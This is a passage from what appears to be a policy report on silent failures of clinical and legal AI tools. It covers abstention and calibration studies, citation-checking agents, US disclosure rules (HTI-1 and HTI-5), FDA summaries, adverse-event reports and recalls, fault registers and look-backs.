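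Wang and colleagues added two checks to find the repeated errors. One compares the reasons given for the eight answers, which should be the same each time if the model has learned the answer. The other retrieves documents that argue against the agreed answer and has the model answer again. The model changed 14% to 27% of its wrong answers and 3% to 6% of its right ones. A changed answer is therefore some evidence of an error, but the model kept most of its wrong answers.

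With both checks, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9% of those wrong. If these rates held for all 746 questions, the system would avoid about 63 of its 100 errors but would also decline about 270 questions it had answered correctly. The method provides a statistical guarantee that limits the error rate, but in this test the limit was 15%, higher than the error rate without any abstention.

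### How often models abstain

A model can abstain only if its developer gives it a way to do so. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice medical questions. Some versions left out a detail essential to the answer, and some added an option to abstain. Adding the option made the models much more uncertain, while removing the detail had little effect. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement.

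Developers should therefore give models an explicit option to abstain. But the result is also worrying, because abstention should depend on whether details are missing rather than on whether the option is offered. A hospital can't rely on a model to abstain when a patient's history is incomplete.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests models on 6,000 questions in six fields, including health and law, and penalises a wrong answer more than an admission of ignorance. The instructions, quoted in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), also tell the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than answering wrongly. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) published the first results, xAI's Grok 4 was the most accurate model, but Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28%.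 The rates of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high.

Newer models also rank differently on accuracy and overall score. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 score higher overall after the test deducts points for wrong guesses. The models answer from memory, without a search tool, so the figures can't predict the error rate of a clinical or legal product. But they show that a buyer who looks only at accuracy may choose a model that guesses more.

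Researchers are also training models to explain why they decline. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards a model for declining questions it can't answer and for pointing out what is missing. In one medical example, other models filled in missing details and settled on a single diagnosis, while the trained model reported that there was too little evidence. An explanation helps staff more than a bare refusal because it shows them what information to supply.

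*Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit errors in answers they had already given. In the training examples, the model answers a factual question rightly or wrongly, the user asks whether it was telling the truth, and the correct reply admits any falsehood. A developer could have software ask this question after every answer. But the researchers chose false answers about facts that the model could be expected to know, so their training gives no reason to expect a model to admit an error that it has learned as fact.

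### Citation checking

A legal research tool can test its citations against an outside source instead of relying on the model's confidence. There are three questions to ask about each one:

| | How software can check | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| **Does the source exist?** | Look up the citation and compare the names | Well, if the database is complete |
| **Is the quotation in it?** | Search the full text for the words | Well, if the full text is available |
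| **Does it support the claim?** | Have a language model read the source and compare | Not well enough to replace a lawyer |

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted errors into excerpts from real appeal briefs and added false case summaries written by language models. They then had AI agents search for the errors using the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. The agent that found the most errors, based on GPT-5, caught 84% of them. It caught 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misrepresented cases, but only 53% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers.

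About 59% of the passages that this agent flagged were correct. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had a lower share of false alarms, at 24% of its flags, but it found only 63% of the errors. The researchers had put errors into half of the excerpts from briefs. Real briefs contain fewer errors, so a larger share of the flags would be false.

Many false alarms came from gaps in the database. The test included 132 correct citations that were missing from CourtListener. An agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, and the GPT-5 agent flagged 25%. A checker should report these citations as "not found" rather than "invented". People without a lawyer suffer most from these gaps because they rarely subscribe to Westlaw or Lexis. Canada has a free database with nearly complete coverage since 2001, so a similar checker should work better there.

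Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested whether fourteen language model versions could tell if a source supports a claim. Each was given a paragraph with a citation and the text of the cited source. When Verma substituted an unrelated case, the models detected the error 93% to 100% of the time. When the case was right but the page was wrong, they detected it only 37% to 61% of the time for court opinions and 52% to 83% for briefs. They often accepted a wrong page because it was about the same topic, and a hurried lawyer might miss a misgrounded citation for the same reason.

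GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 82% of the wrong page numbers in briefs and wrongly flagged 14% of the correct citations. In a brief with 40 citations, two of them wrong, it would flag about seven. The lawyer could save time by reading those seven first, but there would be about a one-in-three chance that the model had missed at least one of the wrong citations. These figures don't directly measure the most dangerous errors, because a wrong page number is usually less serious than a case that contradicts the claim it is cited for.

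A tool that marks every citation as "verified" may also make an answer with an important omission look more trustworthy.

### Whether warnings change decisions

A warning helps only if it changes what the user does. The clearest evidence comes from a randomised trial with American pharmacists in 2023, *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*. Each pharmacist checked 100 mock prescriptions with AI help and 100 without. Half of the pharmacists saw only the AI's advice, and the other half also saw the AI's confidence in that advice.

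In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, pharmacists who weren't shown how certain the AI was became less accurate when its advice was bad, and using the AI slowed them down. Those who were shown its certainty decided faster and were protected against bad advice to approve a wrongly filled prescription. The analysis included only 30 pharmacists, who knew that no patient would take the medicine, so the effect could be smaller in a busy pharmacy.

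Showing an AI's certainty can also backfire. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review, describes a study in which displaying it improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but made them worse when the AI appeared highly certain. This is a serious problem for silent failure because a tool would show the most certainty when making the repeated errors that Wang and colleagues found.

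### The cost of declining

When a tool declines a case, a person has to handle it. If staff need six minutes for each of the 200 cases in the first example, they spend 20 hours on declined cases for every 1,000 the tool receives. Some models decline far more often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of general knowledge, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. Abstaining can also reduce wrong answers. In the same test, two small models had equal accuracy, but the one that abstained more gave wrong answers to 30% of the questions, compared with 59% for the other.

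Marking doubtful answers takes less time than declining to answer, but too many marks lead to alert fatigue. A hospital with staff to recheck 50 cases a day should set the threshold so that the tool refers about 50 a day to them, because they will review any extra cases hastily or not at all.

The burden can also fall unevenly on patients. Suppose a skin tool was trained on few images of dark skin. If its confidence is low for patients with dark skin, it will decline more of their cases and they will wait longer for a diagnosis. If its confidence is wrongly high, it will decline few of their cases and make more silent errors. Mehrtens and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for a conformal tool that meets its 90% coverage target overall, with 92% coverage for white patients and 62% for black patients. A hospital should therefore compare both abstention and error rates between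 groups. Correcting a difference requires separate calibration cases for each group, which are hard to collect for rare diseases.

Developers have commercial reasons to make their tools answer even when confidence is low. As Kalai and colleagues argue, most tests reward guessing over declining to answer, and customers compare products by their test scores. A tool that often declines also makes a poor impression in a demonstration. Few lawyers would pay for a tool that left most questions without a full answer, as Ask Practical Law AI did in the 2024 test. Yet a radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know." Buyers can reduce the pressure to answer by asking suppliers for the error rate at several levels of coverage, so that a product gets credit for the wrong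 answers it withholds.

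## Telling users about limits, changes and faults

A tool can warn a doctor only about doubts that it can calculate. Its developer knows other things that bear on whether to trust it, such as which patients were missing from the training data or what last week's update changed. Users depend on the developer to pass these facts on. The right recipient, moment and form depend on whether the message concerns a limit, a change or a fault:

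| | Limits known at release | Changes made later | Faults found in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who knows first** | The developer | The developer, or the company that supplies its language model | Often a user |
| **Who needs to know** | The committee that buys the tool, and the staff who use it | The people who monitor the tool | Everyone who relied on an affected output |
| **When** | Before purchase, and again at the moment of use | Before the change | As soon as there is good reason to suspect a fault |
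| **Useful form** | Test results for the committee, and a rule built into the software for staff | A version number, a date and a list of what changed | A list of affected cases and what to do about each |

### The US label for predictive tools

The main American attempt to make developers describe the limits of clinical AI was HTI-1, a rule for electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

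From January 2025, a developer that supplied a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, with certified software had to provide 31 "source attributes". These included who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its training data, performance and known risks, and the plan for monitoring it (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). Users had to be able to open a plain-language description from within the software (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024). Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

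In December 2025 the office, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed to drop these requirements. It wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened an attribute, or that the labels had led a hospital to remove a poor algorithm or test one on its own patients. Developers had told the office that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the labels. They also complained that the rule applied to certified record software but not to similar AI sold by many other companies.

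This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the labels had been available for less than a year and the office relied on a lack of public evidence instead of counting how often people opened them. A hospital committee may need to read a label only once, before it buys the tool, so low use on the wards wouldn't show that the label was useless. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and that some commenters said the real readers were governance, procurement and safety teams. The American Hospital Association asked the office to keep the requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

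ONC nevertheless removed both the source attributes and the duty to manage risks in its final rule, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, and the old requirements apply until then. ONC may return to AI oversight in a later rule, but it is unclear whether that would include new labels, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

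The financial arguments for and against the labels both rest on forecasts, and nobody appears to have measured what the labels achieved. When the office introduced them, it estimated that they could save up to $3 billion over ten years by helping hospitals choose better sepsis models. HHS now expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion, but most of HTI-5 has nothing to do with AI.

A hospital that still wants the information will have to ask for it in its contract. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and require them again with every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power. Neither should expect lower prices in return. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) points out that ONC assumes developers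 will invest their savings in new technology.

### Gaps in FDA summaries

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for many of the AI tools that it regulates as medical devices. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined the summaries of 691 devices cleared up to July 2023:

| Missing from the summary | Share of devices |
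|---|---|
| **Study design** | 46.7% |
| **Sample size** | 53.3% |
| **Results of a safety assessment** | 71.8% |
| **Assessment of bias** | 91.3% |
| **Demographics of the people studied** | 95.5% |

Only 24% of the public summaries gave the device's sensitivity, which buyers need to estimate how many patients a tool would miss, and only 6% gave its positive predictive value. FDA reviewers see more than the public does, so a gap in the summary doesn't prove that the developer withheld the data from the FDA. But a hospital has only the summary unless it asks the developer.

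Of the summaries for devices cleared before 2021, 2.5% included an assessment of demographic bias, compared with 19% for later devices. The share that included safety results, however, fell from 37% to 13%.

For most devices, better summaries could not show whether patients benefit, because the studies don't seem to exist. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only 34 of 1,357 authorised AI devices (2.5%) were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time instead of using old records. Researchers had evaluated only three devices by outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission to hospital. Some trials may be missing from the registers, so the true number could be higher.

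### The accuracy claims of Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a rate of less than 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and less than 1 in 100,000 for "severe" ones, which are the same rate.

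The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated Pieces' claims about its error rate under the state's consumer protection law. In September 2024 he announced a settlement and called the figures "likely inaccurate". Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. The settlement did not require the company to pay anything, and no court decided whether the rate was right.

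Under the settlement described by Rangel (2024) in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, Pieces must disclose its accuracy measures clearly in its advertising and tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harms and misuses. It may not make unsubstantiated claims about accuracy. According to the Office of the Texas Attorney General, Pieces also agreed to make sure that hospital staff understand how far they should rely on its products. These terms bind only Pieces and run until 2029, but Singer, Hutnik and colleagues (2024), in *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, suggest that other buyers can use them to draw up questions for their own suppliers.

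A buyer could have questioned the claim with simple arithmetic. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 notes contain a severe error, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 notes and find no severe errors. The buyer would also need to know whether the company had counted errors per note or per sentence, because at 29 sentences a note, one severe error per 100,000 sentences is one per 3,400 notes or so.

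A study of AI-written notes, by Asgari and colleagues, found about 650 major false statements per 100,000 sentences. It used different definitions and included versions with poor instructions, so it can't show that the Pieces figure was wrong. But the Pieces figure is several hundred times lower than this result, so it needs published evidence to support it.

### Notice of changes

A developer should put a version number on every output and update it whenever anything that affects the output changes, including the model itself, the instructions given to a language model, the alert threshold and the mapping of inputs. The faults that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 were in the software around the models, so recording the model's name would not have revealed them.

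Customers need notice before a change, including the date, the parts affected and the developer's test results for the old and new versions. For a risk predictor, the developer should also state whether the distribution of scores will change, because the hospital may have to reset its threshold. Two weeks' notice would give a hospital time to set up both versions in shadow mode. An urgent repair can't wait that long, but the developer can still notify customers the same day.

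A developer can record every change in a log that customers can search, and send a message only if a change affects the model, the inputs or the threshold, or shifts test results by more than an agreed margin. The log needs to include changes that seem harmless, because a developer may not know which ones do harm. Anthropic, for example, did not know that its changes in August 2025 had made answers worse. If a law firm's answers got worse in the last week of August, it could look up in the log what had changed that week. Sending a message about every adjustment to a server, however, would bury the important ones.

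Developers that build on another company's language model must obtain the same notices from that company, or they will have nothing to pass on.

### A register of faults

A fault register is a list of known and suspected faults that every customer can read. Each entry should give the versions affected, what triggers the fault, the earliest date it could have begun and what users should do until it is fixed. Prospective customers should be able to read the register too. With such a register, Veterans Affairs could have learned about the unknown queue, which Cerner's existing customers had already discussed among themselves.

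Customers should also be able to report odd results. One clinic with three odd results can't tell whether they come from a fault or chance, but a developer that sees similar reports from 20 clinics has good reason to investigate.

Faults differ in urgency, so the developer and its customers should agree on deadlines in advance. These are only an illustration:

| Severity | Example | First notice | List of affected cases |
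|---|---|---|---|
| **Critical** | Alerts don't reach anyone | Same day | Within 3 days |
| **Serious** | A risk score is wrong by enough to change treatment | Within 3 days | Within 2 weeks |
| **Minor** | A note has the wrong layout | Next monthly summary | Not needed |

The deadline for notifying users should run from the first credible evidence of a fault, because a developer allowed to wait until it has confirmed the cause could delay the notice by investigating slowly. Some early notices will be wrong, so the first notice should state what is still uncertain, and the developer should withdraw it if the fault proves not to exist.

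Sometimes the organisation that runs a system keeps a fault quiet. WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states, uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the pilot's first three months, the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of the six AI suppliers over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The agency did not announce the demands, which became public in October 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit.

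In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the share to 84%. Clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not approved. Doctors deciding whether to challenge a refusal would have wanted to know this figure, although it isn't an error rate, since some requests may go to a person by design.

### Finding the affected cases

Once someone finds a fault, the organisation has to check past uses for errors (a look-back). Suppose a clinic uses a tool 200 times a day, and an update makes it misread a blood test whenever the laboratory reports the result in a certain unit. This happens in 2% of uses, and nobody notices for 90 days. By then the tool has misread the test in 360 of 18,000 uses.

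The work involved depends on what the clinic kept. If it didn't log versions, it doesn't know when the fault began and may have to search, say, a whole year. If it didn't log inputs, it can't tell which cases involved that unit. At six minutes a case, the options are:

| What the clinic logged | Cases to recheck | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither version nor input** | 73,000 | 7,300 hours |
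| **Version only** | 18,000 | 1,800 hours |
| **Input only** | 1,460 | 146 hours |
| **Version and input** | 360 | 36 hours |

The clinic needs both to go straight to the 360 affected cases. If staff checked a random sample of 200 of the 18,000 cases, they would find about four affected ones. That would be enough to show that something was wrong, but the other 356 would still be unidentified.

If a clinic stores the original inputs, it can run the corrected formula on them and compare the old and new results automatically. Without those inputs, even a full recheck can give the wrong answer, which was a problem in the QRISK2 look-back. A language model may write different text each time, so a clinic that uses a note-writing tool must also keep the original draft to know what the doctor saw.

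These logs contain private information, so a hospital should restrict access to them and set a date for deleting them. That date must allow for how long faults go unnoticed. The QRISK2 fault may have lasted seven years. If the clinic in the example deleted its logs after 30 days, it could find only 120 of the 360 cases.

The clinic should also practise finding affected cases. Once a year, someone can invent a fault, such as a past version misreading a potassium test, and ask the staff to list the cases it affected. The organiser then checks whether the list contains 20 cases chosen beforehand. If five are missing, a real look-back might miss roughly a quarter of the affected patients, and neither they nor their doctors would be told.

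### Drafts of police reports

Keeping the first draft matters when AI writes police reports. Draft One, made by the police technology company Axon, uses audio from an officer's body camera to draft a report, which the officer then edits and signs. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) reported that the software did not keep the original draft. An Axon manager had said this was deliberate, to spare customers trouble over disclosure.

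Suppose a signed police report says a suspect made a threat, but the recording contains no threat. Without the software's draft, nobody can tell whether the software invented the sentence or the officer added it. This matters to the defendant because an officer's addition raises questions about that officer's honesty, while a software error raises questions about every report the software has drafted. Without the drafts, the police force also can't count how many of the software's errors its officers correct.

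California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, requires police reports written with AI to disclose its use. The officer must sign the report to confirm that its facts are correct. The police agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep a record of who used the AI and which recordings the AI drew on.

This is a good model for clinical notes and legal briefs, which the law does not cover. Comparing the draft with the recording shows whether the software made a mistake. An agency would also need a record of the software's version, so that it could find every report drafted while a fault was active. Keeping drafts gives opposing lawyers more to attack, which is a disadvantage for the police or the hospital, but some of those attacks will expose real errors.

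### Whether disclosure prevents harm

Disclosure prevents harm only if users receive the message, understand it and can act on it:

Share of users protected = share who receive it × share of those who understand it × share of those who can act on it

If 80% of users receive a notice, 60% of those understand it, and half of those who understand it can act on it, only 24% of users are protected. Sending the notice to everyone would raise this to just 30%, because many recipients still wouldn't understand it or couldn't act on it.

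Disclosures in medicine and software have failed for different reasons. If the office is right about source attributes, most clinicians never read them. Anthropic's account of its 2025 faults was clear, but customers could act on it only by rechecking everything. The lists of patients that GPs received after the QRISK2 fault worked better, because doctors could look at each case.

General warnings are hard to act on. A line under every answer stating that AI can make mistakes reaches all users and is easy to understand, but users can act on it only by checking everything, which few have time to do. Such a warning may mainly protect the developer, who can later say that the user knew the risk.

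A hospital may also understand a model's limits and have no alternative. If its sepsis model comes with its record system, the hospital can't easily switch to a competitor's. Disclosure still has some value, because the hospital can change the model's threshold or turn it off, but much less than if the hospital could easily switch.

The surest way to handle limits known at release is often to build them into the software, for example by hiding a score when a necessary test is missing. Changes and faults still require a message to users, because the hospital has to decide which threshold to choose or which patients to call back.

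### Developers' reasons for saying less

A buyer can judge a tool from its error rates, the patients it was tested on, the kinds of input it uses and its history of faults, none of which would let a competitor copy it. Developers argue that detailed disclosure would give away trade secrets, which is a fair objection to publishing a model's code or the exact weight of each input. They can still show sensitive details to customers under a confidentiality agreement, provided that the agreement doesn't stop customers from warning others about a danger.

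Liability is a stronger motive for silence. A patient's lawyer can use a fault notice as evidence that the product was defective, so a company's own lawyers may advise it to write as little as possible. Silence has risks too, because an internal email showing that the company knew about the fault and told nobody could look much worse in court than a notice, but only if somebody finds the email. A company that expects a fault to stay hidden has a financial reason to keep quiet, so voluntary disclosure is least reliable for silent failures.

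Developers also warn, with some justification, that customers may get too many notices. If a hospital has 50 AI tools and each sends one notice a month, it receives 600 a year, and staff may stop reading them. Developers can reduce this risk by marking each notice's severity, sending it only to customers whose version and settings are affected, and leaving minor notices in a searchable log.

The complaint that record suppliers must label their AI while other companies need not is true, but the government could make the rules equal by either extending the duty or abolishing it. ASTP/ONC acknowledged that limits on its legal powers prevented it from treating all similar products alike, so extending the duty would probably have required other agencies or Congress to act.

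Some contracts have confidentiality clauses that can stop a hospital from showing another hospital a screenshot of a wrong result, so each customer has to discover the fault for itself. US regulations based on the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 bar developers of certified health software from restricting most communication about its usability, its security or users' experience with it. The rules give special protection to reports of safety hazards made to public bodies. HTI-5 seems to leave this protection in place, because ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) doesn't list the condition on communications among the developer conditions that HTI-5 revises.

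Developers may still restrict communication about parts of the software that users don't see. With an AI tool, this could include how the model works, so a hospital might be allowed to describe a missed alert but not explain its cause. The regulations also don't cover legal research tools. Before signing a contract, a law firm should ask the supplier to remove any clause that would stop the firm from publishing its own test results or telling other customers about errors.

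## Reporting failures to regulators and safety bodies

A developer's notices reach only its own customers, whereas a regulator can require reports from every manufacturer and hospital, look for patterns and press for a correction. Medical devices have had such a system for decades, but it collects reports of individual events that somebody noticed, and silent failures often go unnoticed.

### The US duty to report

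The FDA's device reporting regulation, published in 1995, covers manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, as Babic and colleagues explain. A malfunction counts if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury were it to happen again. Manufacturers usually have 30 days, or five if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals have a narrower duty:

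| | Manufacturer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| **Death that the device may have caused** | Must report | Must report |
| **Serious injury that the device may have caused** | Must report | Must report |
| **Malfunction that could cause either if it recurred** | Must report | May report |
| **Fall in average accuracy, with no known victim** | Depends on what it knows and what it claimed | No duty |

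Suppose a hospital treats 330 patients with sepsis a year and uses a prediction tool that the FDA regulates as a device. If the tool's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, it misses 99 of those patients instead of 66. Some of the extra 33 may be seriously harmed, but nobody can tell them apart from the 66 the tool would have missed anyway. Each case looks like the kind of miss the developer had told the hospital to expect, so the hospital has no obvious event to report.

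Under the regulation, a device malfunctions if it doesn't perform as its labelling claims, so a developer that confirmed a fall below its device's stated sensitivity would probably have to report the fall itself. But the developer must first detect the fall, and it must have stated a sensitivity figure. Most of the FDA summaries that Lin and colleagues examined had no such figure.

Staff also fail to report events they could report. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists three reasons: they don't connect the harm with the device, they don't know how to report it, or their workplace has no habit of reporting. The first is especially likely with a silent failure, because when a patient deteriorates without an alert, the harm seems like bad luck.

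### What the reports contain

The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. More than 98% of the reports came from fewer than five devices, according to the paper, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The paper's table doesn't match the 98% figure, because the four largest product types account for 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%. Most of the reports concern two products, a system that identifies microbes (319 reports) and a blood glucose monitor (275).

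Many reports lack basic facts, and reports about AI devices lack them more often:

| Missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| **Where the event happened** | 100% | 90% |
| **Whether the reporter was a health professional** | 73% | 43% |
| **Date of the event** | 32% | 22% |
| **Reporter's occupation** | 30% | 13% |

Details missing from a failure report matter more for AI than for a hip implant, because a model's accuracy depends on where and on which patients a hospital uses it. Without a place or date, an analyst can't check whether several wrong results came from one hospital or followed one update. Manufacturers can't always get these details later, because some users refuse to help or don't reply.

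The categories can mislead too. Manufacturers must label each event a malfunction, an injury or a death, and 91% of the reports are labeled malfunctions. Only two are labeled deaths, both of people who used the glucose monitor. In one case the family said the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other nothing suggested the device was involved. Some reports labeled malfunctions describe mistakes by users, such as using an expired test strip.

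A serious fault can have very few reports in the database. A platform for monitoring patients' heart rates remotely has only two, both of failures to send emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody came to severe harm, but a repeat could kill someone. Ranking products by their number of reports would put this platform near the bottom.

Nobody knows how often hospitals use each product, which is another reason the number of reports is a poor measure of safety. The TruDi reports have the same limitation. A careful manufacturer may also file more reports than a careless one. Lin and colleagues found no reports for 655 of the 691 devices they studied, which could mean that the devices worked well, that few people used them or that nobody noticed their errors.

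Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to send the FDA quarterly updates on significant changes to a model's training data or to the conditions in which customers use it. Manufacturers would also compare results for similar patients and test accuracy in different groups. This would work better for silent failures than more reports of single events. But manufacturers can't report changes they don't know about, so hospitals would have to share their results with them.

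### Recalls of AI devices

In US law, a recall is the removal or correction of a product that breaks the FDA's rules. A recalled product may stay in use while the company repairs it. Chen, Teng and colleagues explain in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* that companies start most recalls themselves.

The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises the study that Reuters cited in its report on TruDi, which covered devices authorised up to November 2024. Lin and colleagues counted recalls too, as did Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*:

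| | AI devices | Devices recalled | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study summarised by the American Hospital Association** | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |
| **Lin and colleagues** | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |
| **Ren and colleagues** | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | Not counted |

In all three studies, companies had recalled roughly one AI device in 20. It is unclear whether that rate is high. About 43% of the 182 recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the share for comparable devices in general, which suggests that AI devices fail unusually early. But AI devices look safer when measured by recalls per device. Chen and colleagues' figures imply about 18 recalls per 100 AI devices, compared with about 26 per 100 for all devices cleared by the same route.

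Both results could arise even if AI made no difference, because most AI devices are new. In this invented example, each group of devices has 20 recalls a year:

| | Older devices without AI | New AI devices |
|---|---|---|
| **Devices** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Time on the market** | 10 years | 2 years |
| **Total recalls** | 200 | 40 |
| **Recalls per 100 devices** | 20 | 4 |
| **Share of recalls in the first year** | 10% | 50% |

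The published figures don't show whether AI devices are more or less likely to need a recall than others, because AI devices have had less time on the market. Suppose equal numbers of AI and other devices have the same risk of recall each year, but the AI devices have been on sale for two years and the others for ten. The AI devices would have a fifth as many recalls, and the share of their recalls that came in the first year would be five times as high. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that the American Hospital Association told the FDA that most of the more than 1,240 authorised AI devices had won approval within the past three years. A fair comparison would count recalls per year on the market, or only those in each device's first year.

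Ren and colleagues did allow for time on the market, but they had no comparison group without AI. They found a median of 458 days from authorisation to recall, which also partly reflects how new the devices are.

It also matters whether a study counts recalls or devices, because one device can be recalled several times. The 182 recalls average three per recalled device, and in the data from Lin and colleagues a single device accounts for 27 of the 113 recalls. In the study that the American Hospital Association describes, publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but had more than 90% of the recalls. The study suggests that pressure from investors leads to hasty launches. Large companies may also have more customers, who find more faults.

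Many recalls are unrelated to a model's output. Lin and colleagues list recalls for a cracked handle, a weak battery and a scanner loud enough to damage hearing. Ren and colleagues found that companies had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of software-only products. Lin and colleagues also list recalls for silent failures, including flipped images, wrong reference ranges, an underestimated radiation dose and software that could bring up another patient when a doctor compared scans.

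Poor evidence before launch may lead to more recalls later. Ren and colleagues found that 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. The link was much weaker after they adjusted for other differences. Devices whose public documents didn't say whether there had been a study had an estimated 1.39 times the recall risk of those with a study, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference.

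Twenty-two of the 43 recalled devices had no matching event report in MAUDE and no matching safety notice in Europe. Some may have had reports under another name, but someone watching only these public sources might have had no warning about roughly half of the recalled devices.

### FDA guidance and its limits

The FDA says it oversees AI devices through their whole life, from design to everyday use. In 2025 it issued draft guidance on AI software. According to *From Bench to Bedside* (Solaiman, 2025), the guidance covers data management, risk assessment and testing before a device goes on sale, and discusses plans for detecting drift afterwards. Such guidance sets out the agency's recommendations and doesn't by itself oblige a developer to measure accuracy at each hospital.

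The FDA can also approve changes in advance. A developer that expects to retrain its model submits a "predetermined change control plan", which states what it will change, how it will test each new version and what result that version must achieve. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can release updates within those limits without a new application. Congress authorized these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI in December 2024. The plans could prevent some silent failures by requiring a test before each update, but they do much less about drift, which can occur without an update.

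Some software that influences care falls outside these rules. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes certain tools that advise clinicians, provided that the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. This exclusion relies on human review, which was a weak safeguard in the experiments with planted errors. It doesn't cover tools that analyse medical images. The Act also excludes much administrative and record-keeping software, and suppliers of note-writing tools generally place their products in that category. A product's status can change if the supplier adds functions such as suggesting a diagnosis.

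General chatbots are another gap in reporting. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* (2026) notes that clinicians increasingly use them, although they are not regulated as medical devices. When ECRI asked a chatbot whether an electrode for electrical surgery could be placed over a patient's shoulder blade, it wrongly approved the placement, which could cause burns. If a doctor followed such advice, the device rules would not require the chatbot's developer to tell the FDA.

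In autumn 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. Industry groups replied that the agency should not build a new system for AI. The trade association AdvaMed said that robust quality management systems and regulations are already in place, according to RAPS, a publication for regulatory specialists. Manufacturers must already collect feedback, handle complaints and deal with products that don't meet specifications. The medical technology company Olympus added that manufacturers review device logs as well as complaints.

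The industry is right that two sets of rules for one product would cost more and could produce conflicting duties, and the FDA can already inspect a manufacturer's quality system. But users don't complain about errors they don't notice, and logs don't show whether an output was right. Existing controls would be enough only if they included confirmed answers for a sample of cases and set a level of accuracy below which the manufacturer had to act. The FDA could ask for both within the quality system, so collecting confirmed answers matters more than whether the framework is old or new.

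The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to update its reporting forms because the categories of malfunction, injury and death don't cover problems such as model drift. New fields would make reports easier to sort, but failures that nobody noticed would still go unreported.

### ECRI's reporting network

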